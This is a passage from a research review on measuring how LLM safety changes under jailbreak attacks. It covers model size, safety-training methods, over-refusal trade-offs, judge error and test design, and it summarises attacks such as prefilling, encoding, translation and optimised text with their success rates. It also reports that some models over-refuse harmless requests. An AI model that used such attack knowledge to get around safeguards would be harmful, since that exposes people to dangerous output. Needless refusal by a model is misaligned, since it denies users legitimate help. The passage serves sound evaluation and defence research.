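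Harmless requests sent in the same disguise can reveal incapacity as well as over-refusal. If a model can't answer those either, we can't infer anything about its refusals from its low unsafe rate. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Howe and colleagues count only items that a model handled correctly before the attack. This works well for spam but less well for harmful requests, because a refusal before the attack doesn't show that the model could have answered.

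### Within a family and across developers

Larger models from one developer and smaller ones from another differ in more than size. Panfilov and colleagues' fitted lines show how much the other differences can matter. The table gives success rates calculated from those lines for a weak attacker (Mistral 7B, which scored 30% on MMLU-Pro) and the strongest attacker (Qwen2.5 72B, 62%).

| Target | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success rate, weak attacker | Success rate, strongest attacker |
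|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 80% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33% | 4% | 14% |

Llama 2 70B and Qwen2.5 3B have the same capability score, yet the strongest attacker succeeds seven times as often against the Qwen model. The lines fit the Llama 2 models poorly, but no plausible error would explain the 84-point gap. Some of Llama 2's robustness probably comes from over-refusal, since it was known for refusing harmless requests.

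Within the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model is 40 points safer than the smallest against the weak attacker, but the difference almost disappears against the strongest. This dependence on the attacker may be one reason why HarmBench found no effect of size while the larger systems in the latest MLCommons test lost less safety. The MLCommons comparison also includes models from different developers, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of safety effort.

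Models of the same size and similar capability from the same developer can differ in how well they resist attack. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B score 40% and 41% on MMLU-Pro, but the strongest attacker's success rate, estimated from the fitted lines, is 34% against Llama 3 and 69% against Llama 3.1. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the older model against adversarial attacks, and they found that later Llama models were no more robust than their capability would suggest.

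## Training method as a predictor

Meta may have trained Llama 3 against attacks but not Llama 3.1. Outsiders can't confirm this by comparing the finished models, because they also differ in other ways. Researchers who do the safety training themselves can keep everything else the same by training one base model in several ways and running the same tests on each version. If one version is safer on plain requests and another is safer under attack, the difference in training is the likely cause.

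### Plain requests, disguised requests or both

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind on Llama 2 7B. The researchers collected jailbreak tactics that people had used on real chatbots, and had language models apply them to other requests. The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised forms. Every version of the model below had the same general training, plus different parts of WildJailbreak (all figures are percentages):

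| Safety examples added | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, WildJailbreak attacks | Unsafe, human-written templates | Harmless plain requests refused | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
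| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

The model trained on plain examples had an unsafe rate of 1.9% on plain requests, compared with 20.8% for the model trained on disguised examples. Under WildJailbreak attacks, the first model's rate was 57.5% and the second's was 2.5%. Training can therefore change the two rates separately, and in this case a tester who saw only the plain requests would have preferred the model that was less safe under attack.

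The WildJailbreak attacks came from the same process as the training examples, which favours the models that trained on disguised requests. The human-written templates are a fairer test. The gap is narrower on them, at 44% against 16%, but the order is the same. The plain requests are also a different set from the attacked ones, so subtracting one column from another doesn't accurately measure how much a model's safety falls under attack.

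The model trained only on harmful disguised requests probably learned a shortcut, which was to refuse anything that looked like a WildJailbreak prompt. It resisted WildJailbreak attacks almost perfectly, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in the same disguise, and it did no better on the human-written templates than the models trained on plain requests. Adding harmless disguised examples to the training data made the shortcut useless, and the unsafe rate on the templates fell from 44% to 16%.

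### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Many models begin nearly every refusal with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training often changes little beyond those words. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

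A baseline test measures only the product of the two factors. If training brings the first close to zero, the model will do very well on the test even if the second is still close to one.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with and without refusal training. The version without it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 plain requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with a standard refusal phrase. The chat version, which had refusal training, gave none. When they supplied the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a harmful answer, the chat version completed it 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time. This attack, called prefilling, requires control over the start of the model's answer, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

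They then trained the chat model on 256 extra examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the unsafe rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. The success rate fell from 55% to 11% for attacks that alter the randomness of the model's output, and from 37% to 18% for optimised text. The unsafe rate without an attack was already near zero before this training, so it could not have fallen enough to reflect these improvements. Optimised text still worked about half as often as before, so the opening words are probably only part of the reason attacks succeed.

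### Circuit breakers

Another approach acts on the model's internal states instead of its words. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to replace the internal states that normally accompany harmful text with unrelated ones. The model then produces nonsense or stops being useful partway through a harmful answer. A second part of the training keeps its internal states on harmless text as they were.

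| Model | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, average of nine attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 78.9% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 40.9% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

The training lowered the rate of harmful answers both at baseline and under attack. In Llama 3, both rates fell to about a tenth of their earlier levels. The drop in safety under attack shrank from 28.5 points to 2.9, but attacks still multiplied the number of harmful answers by a little over three, as they had before the training. Over-refusal in Llama 3 almost tripled, but from a low level.

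One of the nine attacks alters the numbers that a model receives in place of words. Zou and colleagues reported that it succeeded 16% of the time on Mistral and 10% on Llama. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to this kind of attack. Only someone running the model can attack it this way, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks. Still, the low original success rates were partly due to how the testers had set up the attack.

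### Training several ways to refuse

Arditi and colleagues found that a single internal direction largely governs refusal. This may explain why so many different attacks work, since each needs to suppress only that direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power goes out. Their remedy is to train several independent refusal mechanisms, so that the others still work when an attack disables one.

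The training runs in rounds. In each round, a program finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model. It then removes that direction and all the earlier ones from the model's internal states while the model practises refusing harmful requests. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, each internal state h becomes:

h − QQᵀh

The model can no longer use its old refusal signals, so it has to develop a new one. On harmless requests, the program removes nothing, and training keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds.

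To test whether the mechanisms were independent, the researchers removed all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 8B at once. Its unsafe rate on plain requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with only one direction removed at a time, the same test raised the rate to 97%.

They compared their method with four other kinds of training on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the six attacks were optimised separately against each trained model, which makes this a harder test than reusing old prompts. The figures below are averages over the five models:

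| Training | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, PAIR | Unsafe, average of six attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | 1.9% | 23.9% | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| Harmful openings followed by refusals | 0.5% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 41.2% |
| CAT (disturbs the input's numerical form) | 0.2% | 17.7% | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| LAT (disturbs later internal states) | 0.1% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 38.8% |
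| DeepRefusal (removes one refusal direction) | 0% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Fail-closed | 0% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 20.4% |

The original models gave unsafe answers to between 1.0% and 2.5% of plain requests, or two to five out of 200. Under attack, their average unsafe rates ranged from 11% to 48%. After the extra training, nearly every model's unsafe rate on plain requests was zero, so that rate could not have distinguished the best training method from the worst.

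Fail-closed training had the lowest average attacked rate, but its lead over LAT is only 0.44 points and could be chance. Its advantage in over-refusal is larger. The last column shows over-refusal on 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, taken from the XSTest test set. Fail-closed models refused about half as many of these as LAT models did, but nearly three times as many as the original models. Coalson and Hong used 200 other XSTest requests in training, which probably helped their method on this measure.

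Training on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse, which Qi and colleagues proposed, had uneven results. It cut Llama 3 8B's average attacked rate from 10.9% to 2.2%, but Gemma 2 9B's only from 47.5% to 39.6%. An encoding attack that rearranges the words of a request worked on Gemma 82% of the time both before and after the training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack almost eliminated the model's refusal signal, and that restoring the signal artificially reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Adding a random signal of the same strength barely lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the training had left Gemma dependent on one mechanism.

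Fail-closed training didn't protect every model against prefilling. The fail-closed Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to plain requests and had an average unsafe rate of 0.5% over the six attacks, but its unsafe rate under prefilling was 84% to 88%. After the same training, the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5% under prefilling. So even if we know exactly how a model was trained, we can't assume that the training worked equally well on every model or against every attack.

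### The same lesson, learned better or worse

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a much closer link between the baseline and safety under attack. They started with three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal training had been removed. They retrained each with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the safe answer in each pair it is shown. All five versions of the training used the same pairs, but differed in the order of the pairs and in how often the program updated the reference copy that keeps the model from changing too much at once.

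The results for one of the three models, Yi 1.5 9B, were as follows (unsafe rates in per cent):

| Order of training | AdvBench, plain | SorryBench, plain | Prefilling | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 17.8 | 34.2 | 16.4 |
| Easy to hard | 0.6 | 14.4 | 26.8 | 9.3 |
| Gradually adding harder pairs | 0.4 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 7.7 |
| Three stages, random within each | 0.4 | 10.6 | 24.9 | 7.1 |
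| Three stages, gradually adding harder pairs within each | 0.3 | 6.6 | 15.3 | 2.7 |

The last four versions look identical on AdvBench. Their scores differ on SorryBench, a set of plain requests that these models refused less often, and the resulting ranking is almost the same as under attack. When good models all score near zero on one set of plain requests, a harder set can show some of the differences between them without any jailbreaks.

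The pattern holds across all three base models. For the 15 trained versions, the average unsafe rate on three sets of plain requests has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the unsafe rate under prefilling and 0.94 with the unsafe rate under optimised text. Both correlations are higher than any between plain requests and attacks in HarmBench.

The likely reason is that the 15 versions differ mainly in how well they learned the same behavior. A version that learned it better refuses more requests of every sort. The baseline failed on the WildJailbreak models, which had learned different behaviors. The refusal rate on plain requests should therefore be most useful for comparing models with similar training, such as successive versions from a developer that hasn't changed the kind of examples it trains on.

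Kumar and colleagues' best method also lowered the unsafe rate, averaged over the three models, from 23.5% to 9.9% on plain requests and from 37.4% to 20.9% under five attacks. The drop in safety under attack shrank slightly, from 13.9 points to 11.0, but attacks now doubled the unsafe rate, whereas before they had raised it by about 60%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests stayed at or near zero, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the improvement.

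The order of training also changed the effect of model size. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. When trained in random order, the larger models were much less safe than the smallest, but with the staged method all three were about equally safe. They trained only one model per size and method, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Models that reason before they answer

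Grok 4.1 Fast was safer with reasoning turned on, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Huawei's Pangu 7B were less safe with it on. They sent each model the 520 AdvBench requests, first plainly and then under six attacks, most of which used personas or instructions about the form of the answer.

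| Model | Safe, plain requests | Safe under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
| Pangu 7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Pangu 7B with reasoning | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |

Reasoning roughly doubled the drop in both models. It lowered Qwen3's safety by 1.7 percentage points on plain requests and 23.6 under attack. In log-odds, however, the two reductions were similar, at about 1.0 and 1.1. The effect was therefore present on plain requests, but only as about 14 unsafe answers with reasoning against 5 without, and few testers would consider that difference meaningful.

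Pangu's low baseline needs some caution because it may partly reflect the model's reasoning, not just its final answers. Wang and colleagues counted 86.2% of Pangu's answers with reasoning on as refusals but only 75.0% as safe, so at least 11% were both refusals and unsafe. The judge may have found harmful material in the model's reasoning even though the final answer refused.

Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives an attacker another chance to persuade the model to comply. That could be true of Qwen3 and Pangu, but it doesn't explain Grok. The effect of reasoning probably depends on how a model was trained to use it.

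OpenAI tried to control this directly with deliberative alignment, a method it used for its o-series reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about which of them apply before it answers. In principle this should help with disguised requests, because a model that identifies the underlying request can then check it against a rule, even if the disguise is unfamiliar.

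*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside evidence. Experienced testers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. For each prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains specific dangerous content. A model's risk score is the average percentage of yes answers. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of 500 related harmless prompts that it refuses. FORTRESS has no plain harmful requests, so it measures safety under attack but not how much safety falls from its level on plain requests.

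| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 |
| o3 | 17.20 | 7.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 19.57 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.91 | 4.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.28 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4o | 50.30 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 66.29 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 |

OpenAI's four o-series models averaged 23 on risk, compared with 56 for its four GPT models. Knight and colleagues say the improvement may come from deliberative alignment, but this comparison can't confirm that. The o-series models also reason before answering, which the GPT models do not, and the two groups may differ in other parts of their training. Separating these causes would require comparing two copies of one reasoning model, only one of them trained with deliberative alignment.

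Reasoning alone does not make a model robust. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had the highest risk score of all 26 models. In the Claude 4 models, reasoning was associated with lower risk scores, by 8 points for Sonnet and 2 for Opus, and with slightly less over-refusal.

### Over-refusal as a rival explanation

A model can become safer under attack by getting better at recognising harm or by refusing more prompts of every kind. Across the 26 models in FORTRESS, the rank correlation between the risk score and the over-refusal score is −0.73, so models that resisted attacks better also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and the highest over-refusal score.

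Models therefore differ partly because of how cautious their developers chose to make them. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, over-refusal fell by 18 points and risk rose by 26, which looks like a trade of less over-refusal for more risk. Sonnet 4 looks like a real improvement over 3.7, since risk fell by 12 points while over-refusal hardly changed. Similarly, o3 was almost as resistant as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about a third of the over-refusal.

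Wang and colleagues found the same tension when they applied their six attacks to XSTest, which contains some harmful requests as well as harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in their test, refused 83% of these requests, while Qwen3 8B refused 43%, or 35% in its reasoning mode. Some of those refusals were correct, but Llama 2's resistance to attack came with a general tendency to refuse.

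We can't separate these causes by comparing developers, because a company's models also share its tolerance for annoying users with refusals. If Claude resists an attack that Gemini does not, as in the verse tests, we can't tell from the result alone which part of Anthropic's process to copy.

FORTRESS tested over-refusal with plain harmless requests, as did Coalson and Hong, so a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak could still score well. The WildJailbreak model trained only on disguised harmful requests would have scored well, since it refused just 7% of plain harmless ones.

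## How judges and test settings change the measured drop

Every drop in safety reported so far depends on a judge's labels, and judges make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a judge misses a share m of the harmful answers and flags a share f of the safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is t, the tester observes the harmful answers that the judge catches, t(1 − m), plus the safe ones that it wrongly flags, f(1 − t). Together these give:

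observed rate = f + t(1 − m − f)

If a judge misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly marks a fraction f of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an observed unsafe rate of f. When m and f are the same with and without an attack, this baseline cancels out, and the observed drop in safety is the true drop multiplied by 1 − m − f. When either one differs, part of the observed drop comes from the judge.

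### Error rates that can't hold for every answer

Maple and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 859 answers for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates held for all answers, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of the answers in any test. But the measured unsafe rates were 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack, which would require true unsafe rates below zero.

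The judge's false-alarm rate, f, must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the 859 answers. Any judge that does better than guessing flags harmful answers more often than safe ones, so f can't exceed the observed rate, which was 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The 859 answers all came from attacked requests, which tend to produce odd formats that are hard to label, and the systems in the main test may have given more flat refusals, which are easy to recognise.

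Nobody knows the judge's error rates on the plain answers, and the drop depends heavily on them. All three rows below are consistent with the observed rates of 11.08% and 18.65%:

| Harmful answers missed, plain and attacked | Safe answers flagged, plain and attacked | True baseline | True attacked rate | True drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% and 16.4% | 5% and 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 |
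| 16.4% and 16.4% | 4.8% and 13.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| 5% and 40% | 5% and 5% | 6.8% | 24.8% | 18.1 |

In the second row, attacks have no effect on safety, but the judge wrongly marks more safe answers as harmful when they look strange. In the third row, the judge misses many disguised harmful answers, so the measured drop is less than half the true drop.

Version 0.5 has the same problem. Goel and colleagues measured the judge's miss rate at 17.1% and its false-alarm rate at 29.7% on 921 items, but the observed baseline unsafe rate was only 20.1%, lower than those error rates allow. The attacked rate of 39.9% is possible, but it would correspond to a true rate of about 19%, slightly below the observed baseline. The attacks may still have had an effect, since the judge probably inflated the baseline too, but the 19.8-point drop is hard to take literally.

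Goel and colleagues chose this judge from five candidates, preferring one that flags too much to one that misses harm. If 20% of answers were unsafe, the published error rates imply that one candidate would have reported 4%, another 78%, and the chosen one 40%. A version of the chosen judge for questions with images missed 5.5% and falsely flagged 9.0% on plain requests. This suggests that errors are rarer without an attack, although those questions followed a simple template.

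Human labels also have limits. In version 1.0, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the two judgements behind the verdict, scoring 0.54 on whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gives practical help. One person labelled the remaining answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even lower judge accuracy. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had already flagged, from four open-weight models, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These figures exaggerate how often judges are wrong in a normal test, because the selection removes refusals that are easy to judge. The differences between models are still informative. HarmBench's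 judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

### Answers that comply but don't help

Judges disagree partly because they define a successful attack differently. In 2023, researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. They proposed a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is.

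Five people rated 1,361 answers to requests altered by 17 attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did, and its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. HarmBench's judge scored them 0.01 higher, with a correlation of 0.82. The two StrongREJECT judges had correlations of 0.85 and 0.90.

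Models give useless answers more often under attack, so a judge that counts every non-refusal as harmful will tend to exaggerate the drop in safety. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, which meant the attacks couldn't make it more willing to help. The attacks that best got past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Huang and colleagues add that attacks fill answers with irrelevant text, which misleads even judges that assess content.

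A usefulness test isn't right for every hazard, however. Faulty bomb instructions may be harmless, but hate speech should count as a violation even if it is badly written.

### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests. The average attack success rate was 68% when they scored the results with a list of refusal phrases, 20% with a trained classifier, and 27% with Qwen3 30B following the StrongREJECT instructions.

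Translating requests into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the phrase list and the classifier, but last by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Qwen3 wasn't always stricter than the classifier, though. It gave a fictional-scene attack a success rate of 37%, while the classifier gave it zero.

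Their results also give each model's drop, averaged over the eight attacks:

| Judge | Unsafe under attack: Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Drop in points: Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 44.8 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| Classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 14.8 | 17.8 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 10.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

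All three judges rank the models in the same order under attack, with Llama 2 safest and Vicuna least safe. The model that lost the most safety depends on the judge. It was Qwen3 8B according to the phrase list and Vicuna according to the classifier, while Qwen3 30B's judgments gave a tie for the largest loss. Three models are too few to generalise from, and nobody checked these judges against independent human labels. Qwen3 30B also helped write the prompts or guide the search in two of the attacks, so it wasn't a neutral judge of them.

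### Unequal tries and chosen settings

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison can be unfair if one attack gets more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2023 result in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B and an older one 31%. The new attack, which changes how randomly the model chooses its words, was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new attack's success rate on a single answer stayed near 20% for nearly all randomness settings, so most of its advantage came from the extra tries.

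The same mismatch can inflate a drop. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests once. On Llama 2 7B, the unsafe rate was 31% on plain requests and 88% under the best attack, a drop in safety of 57 points. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and got harmful answers to 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but most of the 57 points could come from the number of tries.

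Some of those requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Requests like these raise the share that models answer without an attack, which leaves less room for a drop in safety. If a fifth of a test's requests are harmless and every model always answers them, a 40-point drop on the rest becomes a 32-point drop overall.

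Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary level of randomness. With one try per request, Llama 2 7B's baseline was zero under all three judges. With 100 tries, it rose to 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3, while an informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. As judged by Qwen3, repeating the plain requests therefore succeeded more often than the eight attacks did on average (10%).

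They also changed the search budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. Cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one lowered its success rate from 64% of requests to 16%, while giving the fictional-scene attack five answers instead of one raised its rate from 32% to 66%.

Settings within a single attack matter as well. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an encoding attack with 36 combinations of settings on 100 HarmBench requests:

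| Model | Best setting | Average setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They recommend publishing all three figures and the gap between best and average as a share of the best. That share is 0.80 for Mistral. The last column needs care because testing 36 settings gives the attack 36 tries at each request, and repeating one setting 36 times might have succeeded on many of the same requests.

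The models rank in the same order in all three columns, but not in every individual setting. With the lightest encoding, Qwen3 averaged 40% and Llama 10%. With a somewhat heavier one, Llama averaged 6% and Qwen3 3%. These counts are small, but Qwen3 has only 0.6 billion parameters and may well have been unable to follow the heavier encoding, which would be another case of safety through incapacity.

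*JailbreakBench* (2024) found that running a model through a hosting service instead of locally changed attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 points. The date of a test can matter more for closed models. After the benchmark released its optimised-text prompts, their success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models against them.

### Errors that change the order of models

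Judge error can leave a ranking untouched or reverse it, depending on where the error varies:

| The judge's error rates | Order of models under attack | Order of their drops |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all models, with and without attack | Stays the same | Stays the same, but every drop shrinks |
| Same for all models, but different under attack | Stays the same | Can change |
| Different from model to model | Can change | Can change |

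The middle row follows from the formula. Suppose the judge misses 5% of harmful answers to plain requests and 40% of those given under attack, and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers in both cases. Under attack, one model's true rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 32%, and another's rises from 40% to 75%. The second model's safety falls more, by 35 points compared with 30, but the tester would measure a drop of about 16 points for the first model and 5 for the second.

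This judge error would add some noise to the correlation between baseline and attacked rates but otherwise leave it unchanged, because the judge scales every model's rate in the same way within each condition. Evidence on whether the baseline predicts safety under attack is therefore more reliable than evidence on whether it predicts the drop.

Judge errors do the most damage when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a true unsafe rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge misses 24% of harmful answers and flags 16% of safe ones from the first system, but misses 10% and flags 30% from the second, so the observed unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for a harmful answer, but rarely made this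 mistake with other models. If a judge misreads a model's style both with and without the attack, the error also creates a false correlation between baseline and attacked safety.

MLCommons' relative grades remove some of the error that all systems share, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the grades can't remove error that varies with the length and format of the answers.

### The smallest test that could find a stable drop

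Some models may lose more safety than others whatever the attack. To find out, a tester has to separate that tendency from everything else that affects a measured drop:

drop = overall average + model + attack set + (model × attack set) + chance

The "model" term is the stable effect. With one attack set, nobody can tell it from the interaction in brackets. With one run, nobody can tell the interaction from chance. If V stands for the variance of each term, K for the number of attack sets and R for the number of runs of each, the share of the variation between models' average drops that reflects a stable effect is:

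V_model / (V_model + V_interaction/K + V_chance/(K·R))

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for the model effect, 15 for the interaction between model and attack set, and 5 for chance. With ten runs of one attack set, the model effect accounts for a 0.31 share of the variance in the measured drop. With two runs of each of five attack sets, which is the same number of tests, its share is 0.68. Extra runs can't make up for a narrow choice of attacks. Maple and colleagues similarly describe MLCommons version 1.0 as a first run for estimating how much variation each part of the test adds.

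Testers should give every model the same requests in plain and attacked form, with the same number of tries on each. The attack sets should cover different classes of attack, and testers should fix the settings in advance without tuning them on the models under test. Each attack set also needs its own run of the plain requests. If all the sets shared one run, a refusal rate that was high by chance would enlarge every drop and look like a stable property of the model.

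Repeated runs should regenerate both the attack prompts and the answers, since both involve randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that an attack's success rate can fall by up to 30 points when a prompt has to work more than once.

Finally, people who don't know which condition an answer came from should label a random sample from each, including answers that the judge passed as safe. The tester can then estimate m and f separately for plain and attacked requests and work backwards to the true rate:

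t = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

This takes a lot of labelling. If f is about 5%, checking 200 safe answers in each condition leaves a standard error of about 2.4 points in a drop the size of MLCommons' latest one, not counting uncertainty in m. Judges can make different mistakes on different models, so each model needs its own check. Eight models would need at least 3,200 human labels.
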